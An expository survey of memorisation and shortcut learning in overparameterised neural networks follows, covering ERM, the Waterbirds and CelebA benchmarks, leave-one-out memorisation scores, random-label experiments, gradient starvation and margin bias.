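# Memorisation and shortcut use in overparameterised neural networks

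## Several rules can fit the same training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the animal in it. Training finds a rule connecting the two, so nobody has to write one down. It does this by adjusting the weights until the network's outputs match the labels people have given to a set of examples. A network can match those labels without learning what makes them right, either by memorising examples or by using shortcuts. It memorises an example when it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. It uses a shortcut when it relies on something that merely tends to accompany the label, such as the grass under a cow.

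The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function scores how wrong the network is on each example, and training searches for the weights with the lowest average score over the training set:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, n for the number of training examples, and ℓ for the loss on the example with input x_i and label y_i. An overparameterised network has enough capacity to fit all n examples. Deep networks usually have more capacity than they need for this. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues point out in *MaskTune* (2022) that these networks can fit even completely random data, where there is no rule to learn. Reaching zero or near-zero training error is called interpolation.

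Interpolating the training data does not determine what a network does on other inputs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with a very high-order polynomial fitted to points on a straight line. Many settings of the coefficients w_j give curves that pass through every point exactly, and most of those curves bend away from the line between the points. Adding the penalty Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1, selects the straight line from these exact fits, because the penalty grows with the order j of each term and the line uses only the lowest-order terms. Network training seems to favour some solutions in a similar way even without an added penalty. The statistical review *Deep learning* (2021) describes training algorithms as inducing a bias that distinguishes between models that fit the data equally well.

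Researchers test how well a network handles new inputs by holding back some of the labelled examples from training. They usually split the data at random, so the held-out and training examples come from the same distribution (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). In use, the inputs may come from a different source, such as a new hospital or camera. A difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is a distribution shift, and a test set built to include such a difference is out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.

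### Stars, moons and four kinds of rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by how far beyond the training data they keep working. Its toy task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller.

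Some rules fail even on the training set, such as "answer *star* if there is a white pixel", because the moons contain white pixels too. Overfitting rules give the right answer on the training pictures but not on new pictures from the same source. The extreme case is a list of the training pictures with their labels. (Usage varies, and many people take "overfitting" to mean a very close fit combined with poor predictions, as *Deep learning* notes, although a network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well.) Shortcut rules also pass the i.i.d. test and fail only under distribution shift. The toy task has two, going by location and counting white pixels. The intended rule goes by shape, so it still works when the objects move or change size.

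When Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on these pictures, it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer matched the label, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where stars appear. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as the data.

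Training accuracy cannot distinguish the overfitting, shortcut and intended rules, since all of them score 100%. The ERM formula depends on the network only through its outputs on the n training inputs, so two rules with the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, even if they differ on other inputs.

An i.i.d. test set gets rid of the overfitting rules but leaves location and shape tied, and more data of the same kind does not break the tie. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, make this point with a standard bound from learning theory. Suppose a rule takes k bits to write down, in some description language fixed in advance, and fits n randomly drawn training examples without a mistake. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

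$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 0.7%. The bound is the same whether the 100-bit rule is a shortcut or the intended rule, and it is tighter for the shortcut if the shortcut is shorter. It applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

The same ambiguity occurs outside toy problems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models that performed equally well on i.i.d. data performed differently on stress tests, which measure behaviour that an ordinary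 test set does not.

### Relevant features and shortcut features

A relevant feature, also called a core or intended feature, is a property of the input that determines the label even when conditions change. A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Combining the hospital with its pneumonia rate let the detector predict reasonably well, but not on scans from new hospitals.

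*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field has not agreed on a formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers one candidate, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training distribution, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in the deployment distribution it carries no such information.

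That fits a case D'Amour and colleagues cite, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had made around the lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, so the ink did add information. It fits the stars and moons badly, because shape alone determines the label there and location adds nothing, yet the network used location anyway. The looser wording covers both cases. The difference between them affects what one can hope to fix. Ignoring the ink lowers accuracy on the training distribution, but a perfect rule was available for the stars and moons, and training did not produce it.

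### Waterbirds and CelebA

Many experiments use datasets with a shortcut that the researchers know in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built one called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is *waterbird* for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and *landbird* for all other species. The bird is the relevant feature, and the shortcut is the background, which shows either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

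The same paper set up a second task on CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut feature is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the group sizes for both datasets:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
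| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 1% |

Majority groups contain the training examples for which the shortcut gives the right label, and minority groups contain the fewer examples for which it gives the wrong one. For Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists landbirds on land and waterbirds on water as the majority groups (4,555 images in total), and landbirds on water and waterbirds on land as the minority groups (240 in total).

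Gender predicts hair colour in CelebA less neatly than the dataset's usual description suggests. About 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, according to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024). The rule "women are blond, men are not" would therefore mislabel about 73,000 training images, far more than a rule that calls everybody non-blond. A model can still use being male as strong evidence against being blond, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say that ERM would label male images dark-haired. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) accordingly treats only blond men as a minority group and the other three combinations of gender and hair colour as majority groups.

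Worst-group accuracy is a model's test accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, and worst-group error is 100% minus that figure. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM until it fitted the training data. On Waterbirds, it reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, training accuracy was near-perfect in every group, while test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

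The average accuracy reported for Waterbirds is high partly because it weights each group by its share of the training data. The test set is balanced and the training set is not, so this weighting estimates the accuracy on an i.i.d. test set. A group with 1% of the weight can lose 40 points of accuracy and lower the average by only 0.4 points.

### A shortcut for most birds, memory for the rest

Location alone predicts every label in the star-and-moon training set. In Waterbirds, the background gives the wrong label for 240 training images, yet the network labelled all 240 correctly, so it must have used something besides the background for those images. It does not seem to have learned to recognise the birds reliably, because when it was tested on new images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, its accuracy on the worse of the two groups was not far above 50%.

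Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the same gap in overparameterised models on both datasets, with the highest test errors in the smallest groups. They interpret this as a sign that the models fit the minority examples through patterns that do not generalise, which they informally call memorising. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, looked for more direct evidence on Waterbirds. They estimated how much including each image in the training set helps the network classify that image correctly. Under ERM, the scores were higher for birds on the mismatched background than for the rest, as one would expect if the network stores those images individually. In the taxonomy's terms, such a network combines a shortcut rule for the majority with an overfitting rule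 for the minority. Bayat and colleagues warn that memorising the minority can completely hide the shortcut's failure, because training accuracy does not reveal it.

Networks probably rarely rely on a single rule. A network that classified new birds by background alone would score 0% on waterbirds on land. The ResNet-50 scored at least 60.0% on every group, so it must have learned something about the birds themselves.

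Sagawa and colleagues also trained models too small to fit all the training data, giving extra weight to the minority groups, and these models learned patterns that held for both majority and minority groups. A large network could in principle learn the same patterns, memorise only the training images on which they fail, and still reach 100% training accuracy. The ERM objective does not favour a network that uses the background and memorises the birds on mismatched backgrounds over one that uses the bird and memorises a few unusual birds, so the objective alone does not explain why training so often produces the first.

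## What counts as memorising an example, and how it is measured

We can say that a network has memorised the 240 mismatched birds in Waterbirds only if we can distinguish memorised images from those it gets right by following a rule. The first experiments on memorisation avoided this problem by using data with no rule to learn.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on real data and on a copy with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. The table gives their results for two versions of a network called Inception, trained without the usual measures against overfitting (weight decay, dropout and data augmentation). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes.

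| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels necessarily had chance-level test accuracy, but surprisingly, they still fitted the training set. This took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true labels. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, by learning the patterns that remained and memorising the examples that didn't fit them. Test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

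The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which are in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights. The Inception network used for CIFAR-10 had 1.6 million.

These results ruled out one explanation of why large networks predict well on new data, namely that they can represent only a limited range of rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if networks were limited in this way, their training and test errors would have to be close together. Random labels force the test error up, but the training error was close to zero.

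The experiments left open how much networks memorise when the labels are real. A network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels may have little need to when the labels depend on the images. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, defined memorisation as what networks do when trained on noise, and checked whether networks do the same on real data. In one test, they trained a small network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, the examples were about equally hard, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. Examples stored one by one should all be about equally hard to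 learn, so the network was evidently doing something else with the real data.

Arpit and colleagues also randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made it harder for the network to fit random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

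They concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. This finding concerns the order of learning across the whole training set. A network that uses patterns for most of its data can still memorise thousands of examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that even with dropout and similar measures, the networks in these experiments memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly.

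### Is a memorising network a lookup table?

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested whether a network that has fitted random labels works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each image. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, each from different starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set. Gu and Tresp (2019) had earlier used the phrase "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize" to sum up a similar comparison in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*.

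A literal lookup table has no entry for a new image, so something else must determine the answer. The 20 networks' answers depended on their starting weights. They would have agreed if they had all followed a common rule, such as giving each new image the label of the most similar training image, with similarity measured the same way in every network.

Attri and Guth also counted how many times training must present each example before the network fits it. If the entries were independent, this number would not depend on how many other examples there were. They trained on sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images, and the number fell as the set grew, even with random labels. The presentations needed to reach 95% training accuracy roughly followed

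$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where n is the number of training images. The fitted value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for true labels, random labels and random pixels alike, while a was about 10.3, 34.7 and 29.4 respectively. With b at 75,000, the formula gives about 59 presentations per image for 3,125 randomly labelled images and 36 for 50,000.

This counts against fully independent entries, but it may only reflect a fixed number of weight updates that a network needs before it can fit much of anything. The networks trained on batches of 108 images, so one pass through the data took about 29 updates for the smallest set and 463 for the full one. The b/n term therefore amounts to about 700 updates (75,000 divided by 108) whatever the size of the set. A fixed start-up period would also explain why b hardly differs between true and random labels. In a second group of runs, Attri and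 Guth kept the number of updates per pass constant, and the benefit of more data disappeared for the larger sets of random pixels. These runs do not rule out the start-up explanation, because they also raised the learning rate in proportion to the size of the set, so the total adjustment per pass still grew. Each setting had only one run, and the paper offers the formula as a compact description of the measurements.

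Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, that networks needed more passes to fit noise as the dataset grew. They used fully connected networks, but it is unclear which difference between the two studies explains the conflicting results. The lookup table still describes fairly well how such a network performs on its training set, but it is a poor description of how the network trains or how it answers on new images.

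### The leave-one-out score

Random labels guarantee memorisation. In real data, a network may have to memorise some examples and not others, so measuring it there takes a definition that applies to one example at a time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what seems to be the first formal one:

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

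Here A is the training procedure, S is the training set, S^{\i} is S without example i, and h is a trained network. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 95% of networks trained with an image classify it correctly, and 20% of networks trained without it do, the image scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

Feldman counts a label as memorised if its score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5. Feldman and Zhang use 0.25, so the cut-off is a convention. The score describes a training procedure and a dataset together. One trained network is not enough to compute it, because it depends on how networks trained without the image classify that image.

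The definition implies that the error rate on an example when training includes it equals the error rate when training leaves it out, minus the score. In the example above, 5% = 80% − 75 percentage points. A network that fits its whole training set makes no errors on those examples, so each example's score equals its error rate when training leaves it out.

Averaging over all examples gives an identity that Feldman also states. The expected average score equals the expected test error minus the expected training error:

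$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{mem}(A, S, i)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\text{test error}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{training error}]$$

The identity holds only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training set. Strictly, the test error is that of networks trained on one fewer example, but this rarely matters. The identity gives rough estimates of memorisation in the random-label experiments. For the Inception network on CIFAR-10, the average score was about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random labels, although the network's capacity was the same in both cases.

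An average score of 0.14 could mean that 14% of the images score 1 and the rest 0, or that every image scores 0.14, so telling these cases apart requires the individual scores.

### Estimating the score

Measuring the score directly requires retraining many times without each image. Feldman and Zhang estimate that this would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images and a standard deviation below 0.1. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Every network then contributes to the estimate for every image, either as one trained with the image or as one trained without it. Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train on a given image and about 1,200 do not. If 2,660 of the 2,800 and 240 of the 1,200 classify it correctly, the estimate is the difference between the two accuracies, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. With 4,000 networks, their bound on the root-mean-square error is about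 0.035.

The estimate uses training sets 30% smaller than the full one, so it does not exactly match the definition. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 networks each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet. About 32% of ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images scored above 0.25. High scores were much less common on MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has many examples. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Other architectures gave similar scores, especially if their accuracy was similar.

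They also tried a faster method, which failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets, keeping the other layers fixed. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 images scored above 0.25. Most of the memorisation had taken place in the fixed layers, which had already trained on every image, including those left out of a given subset.

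Other methods avoid retraining by approximating influence, the effect of one training example on the prediction for another. The leave-one-out score is an example's influence on itself, or self-influence. Influence functions estimate self-influence by using the derivatives of the loss to approximate how the weights would shift if the example were missing. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) used influence functions to measure memorisation in language tasks, and Bayat and colleagues used a related approximation, TRAK, on Waterbirds.

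*SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a review of the field, recommends retraining wherever the computing budget allows. The theory behind influence functions relies on assumptions that deep networks do not satisfy, such as a strongly convex loss. Several of the reviewed studies found that influence-function estimates correlate poorly with true leave-one-out values, and the problem seems to get worse in larger and deeper networks.

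### Cows, camels and a wrong label

The definition gives less obvious results in some cases. The table below applies the score to images from a training set in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, an example used by Bayat and colleagues. The figures are invented. The second column gives the rule that networks learn from the rest of the data.

| Training image | Rule learned from the rest | Correct if included | Correct if left out | Score |
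|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Background | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Cow on grass | Animal | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Cow on sand | Background | 100% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Cow on sand | Animal | 100% | 97% | 0.03 |
| Cow on grass, labelled "camel" | Either | 100% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Very unusual cow with an exact duplicate | Either | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The mislabelled cow scores near 1 because nothing else in the data supports its label. The correctly labelled cow on sand can score almost as high, so a high score does not show that a label is wrong. Feldman explains when a training procedure could tell the difference. If the dataset has many similar images, the procedure can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. If the image is the only one of its kind, the procedure has nothing to check the label against. If the annotators had consistently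 labelled calves "camel", a network could learn each calf's label from the others, and each calf would score near zero.

The memorisation score of the cow on sand depends on what networks learn from the other images. Real cases fall between the two rows. In the worst Waterbirds group, the ResNet-50 had 100% training accuracy and 60.0% test accuracy, so the identity for average scores implies an average score of about 0.4.

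The duplicated cow scores zero because removing one copy leaves the other in the training set. Yet the network may well have stored that picture, and may have had no other way to get it right. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that this insensitivity to duplicates is an advantage for finding memorised rare examples, since an image with a copy is less rare. The subset method would give the cow an estimated score of about 0.3, above the 0.25 threshold, because about 30% of the networks that lack one copy also lack the other. This matters in practice because CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates.

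A network that uses the background as a shortcut classifies a photo of a cow on grass correctly without having trained on it, and so does a network that recognises cows, so the memorisation score is near zero in both cases. A low score shows that the rest of the training data was enough to get the label right, but not which feature the network used. If the background matched the label in every training image, every image could score near zero even though the network had learned nothing about cows.

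### Other meanings of the word

Many papers have defined memorisation as overfitting, measured by the gap between training and test error. Usynin and colleagues consider this dated, partly because an average over the dataset cannot identify which examples a network memorised. The gap equals the average leave-one-out score, so overfitting and memorisation are closely linked. But a network with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy has memorised more than a network with 80% on both, and it is also more accurate on new images. Feldman argues that the best achievable accuracy can require memorisation. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) also reject the idea that overfitting and memorisation are the same. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, they measure memorisation with an extra output layer that tries to predict random labels.

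Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, divide overfitting into memorisation of individual samples and reliance on spurious features that many samples share. Their networks were trained to detect tumours in images of prostate tissue and tested on images from patients who were not in the training set. Suppose such a network learned a quirk found in all the images from one patient. Leaving one of these images out of training would hardly change the prediction for it, because the network would still learn the quirk from the patient's other images. The image's memorisation score would therefore be low, even though the quirk does not help with new patients. Detecting the problem would require leaving out all of that patient's images together.

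In work on language models, memorisation often means that a model can reproduce training text almost word for word. The leave-one-out score instead measures how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of that text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used it to distinguish rare, specific information that models had memorised from common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method, which compares models trained on subsets with and without a given text. Across 400 models, the high-scoring texts were generally unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual text. A model might recite a speech that appears in thousands of training documents, yet each document would score near zero because removing one would change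 almost nothing. A document can also score high when the model cannot recite it, because training on it makes its words easier to predict.

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, use "memorization" to cover shortcuts as well. They call reliance on a shortcut "heuristic memorization" and the storing of individual examples "example-level memorization". Both let a network fit its training labels without using the relevant feature. Bansal and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varies across inputs (its entropy) and how much one neuron's activity reveals about another's (their mutual information). Networks that relied on a shortcut had low entropy and high mutual information, so their neurons varied little and largely duplicated one another. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels had high entropy and low mutual information.

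The pattern held for handwritten digits whose colour indicated the label and for film reviews containing adjectives that did the same. It held only partly when networks predicted people's occupations from their biographies, where gender is a natural shortcut. The network trained on the original data had the lowest entropy, as expected, but entropy did not consistently rank the networks trained on less biased versions.

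The leave-one-out score also distinguishes memorisation from shortcut use. If every digit's colour reveals its label, a network can rely on colour alone and no image need have a high score, whereas with shuffled labels nearly every image has one. Using one word for both also makes it harder to ask why a network that relies on the background in Waterbirds memorises the birds whose background doesn't match their type.

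## Shortcut features, why they are learned early and how rare they can be

Networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset often rely on the background, even though the bird predicts the training labels better. Something besides reliability must therefore affect which features networks learn.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The two are hard to separate in photographs, so the researchers built artificial datasets in which they could set each one independently.

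Each example started as two hidden numbers, one for the relevant feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matched the label, +1 or −1, with a chosen probability, called the feature's predictivity. This was 0.9 for the relevant feature and at most 0.9 for the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues multiplied each number by a scaling factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the results to form the network's input. A larger scaling factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity. In other runs, they passed a feature through extra layers of random transformations, which a network has to undo before it can use the feature.

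Even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut in these data, so the paper defines shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance on it. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied more on the shortcut than on the other feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

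Hermann and colleagues also analysed two-layer networks mathematically using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation that treats a very wide network as a model whose output changes linearly with its weights, so the features it can use stay fixed during training. In this approximation, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their scale. A network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and distance between the two classes. Higher availability can therefore compensate for lower predictivity. The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network. It also assumes little variation within each class and replaces the exact ReLU formula with a simpler one.

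The same thing happened with images. In one task, the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape. When the shortcut shape was scaled up by a factor of four, the network relied on it too much even if it was the less predictive of the two. On versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on these images. The background is probably such an available feature partly because it is large and colourful.

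### Gradient starvation

A head start for one feature can slow the learning of another. To see why, let m be the network's output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. This margin is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is then log(1 + e^(−m)), and each example's contribution to a gradient update is multiplied by

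$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This factor is 0.5 for a margin of 0, about 0.12 for a margin of 2, and 0.018 for a margin of 4.

Suppose most training images contain both a highly available shortcut and a less available relevant feature. At first, every image has a factor near 0.5, and the updates strengthen the network's response to both features. The response to the shortcut grows faster, which raises the margin on all the majority images. Once their margins reach 4, these images contribute about one twenty-eighth as much to the updates as they did at the start. They also contain most of the evidence for the relevant feature, so the network now learns that feature very slowly, even though the feature still predicts the labels equally well. The only images that still contribute strongly are the exceptions, whose margins the shortcut lowers.

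Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, and showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a definition based on strength instead of frequency. Feature i starves feature j if

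$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the fully trained network's response to feature j. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the other. They proved that this happens to the weaker of two features when the same examples carry both. The proof uses the NTK approximation and assumes two classes, two features and only a small overlap between them. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this notion of strength combines predictivity and availability, so it cannot show which of the two is responsible.

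Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with points in a plane that belonged to two curved, interlocking classes. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. None of the changes they tried (longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser) restored the curved boundary.

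Their test on Colored MNIST is harder to interpret, because colour was more predictive than shape in training and a network could be expected to prefer it even without starvation. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. Colour matched the label for 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but for only 10% of the test data. The digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, because 25% were deliberately wrong. A network with standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, while one trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test data. If the two parts of the training data were the same size, colour would be right about 85% of the time, and adding shape would not improve on that. The 91.1% training accuracy therefore suggests that the network had also memorised some of the training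 examples whose colour did not match the label.

CelebA provides better evidence because gender predicts the label much less reliably in that dataset. The theory implies that penalising large outputs, instead of large weights, should stop one feature from starving another. A version of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. This result fits the theory, but the researchers tuned four settings to get it, and the penalty could have helped for reasons other than preventing starvation.

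Starvation can also be useful, because neglecting weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the strong feature still works on new data. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow an example in which a network studies a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but once the network follows them, it makes no more errors from which to learn chess.

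### A preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that shortcut use can persist even after long training, because the solution towards which training moves can itself rely on the shortcut. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins after the model classifies every training example correctly. This favours the max-margin classifier, which, for a given size of weights, keeps the closest training examples as far from the decision boundary as possible.

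In Puli and colleagues' task, one feature predicted the label perfectly, while a shortcut with a larger scale predicted it only some of the time. The trained model still depended more on the shortcut. It used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and overfitted the rest. The final training loss was around one billionth, so the model was not stuck at a poor solution. Puli and colleagues also proved that the bias towards large margins produces this dependence in their setting.

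To see how scale matters, suppose the shortcut takes the values +10 and −10, and the relevant feature takes +1 and −1. To give a majority example a margin of 1, a linear classifier needs a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut or 1 on the relevant feature. With the size of the weights fixed, using the shortcut puts majority examples much further from the boundary, but it puts the exceptions on the wrong side. If the input contained only these two features, the max-margin classifier would use only the relevant one. The shortcut is the better choice only if the classifier can fit the exceptions through other details. The linear models of Hermann and colleagues may have shown so little bias because their inputs contained only the two features and they were trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

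### Which feature leads, and for how long

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, worked out when the shortcut leads at the start of training, as the basis for a method of selecting training data. Let α be the share of training examples in the majority groups, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the relevant feature. Strength here means how quickly the network's output responds to a feature when all the examples agree about it. The shortcut leads if

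$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

At the start of training, the average gradient factor is 0.5 for every example. The relevant feature agrees with every label, so all the examples push the network's response to it in the same direction, and that response grows at a rate of β_c/2. The shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of the examples and disagrees in the rest. These two groups push the response to the shortcut in opposite directions, which leaves a net share of 2α − 1 and a growth rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2. The margin on a majority example grows at the sum of the two rates. On a minority example, it grows at the relevant feature's rate minus the shortcut's, which is negative when the condition holds. Early training then makes the network less accurate than chance on the minority examples.

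In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so 2α − 1 is 0.9, and the shortcut leads if β_s is more than about 1.11 (1/0.9) times β_c. The table gives the threshold for other values of α.

| Share of majority examples (α) | Net agreement with the label (2α − 1) | Shortcut leads if its strength exceeds the relevant feature's by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
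| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The condition separates availability (β) from predictivity (2α − 1), much as Hermann and colleagues did. If the two features are equally strong, the relevant one leads as long as there are any exceptions. But when exceptions are rare, a small advantage in availability puts the shortcut ahead. In a linear model, strength is the square of a feature's scale, so at α = 0.95 a shortcut about 5% larger in scale would lead.

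The proof uses the NTK approximation and assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, that each feature has the same strength in every example, and that the network's initial outputs average zero. It covers the average over random starting weights, for an early period of unspecified length. Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths as unknown, so the condition does not predict which feature a network will learn first on a real dataset. They checked the order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds by showing it whole images, birds alone and backgrounds alone. For landbirds on land, its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

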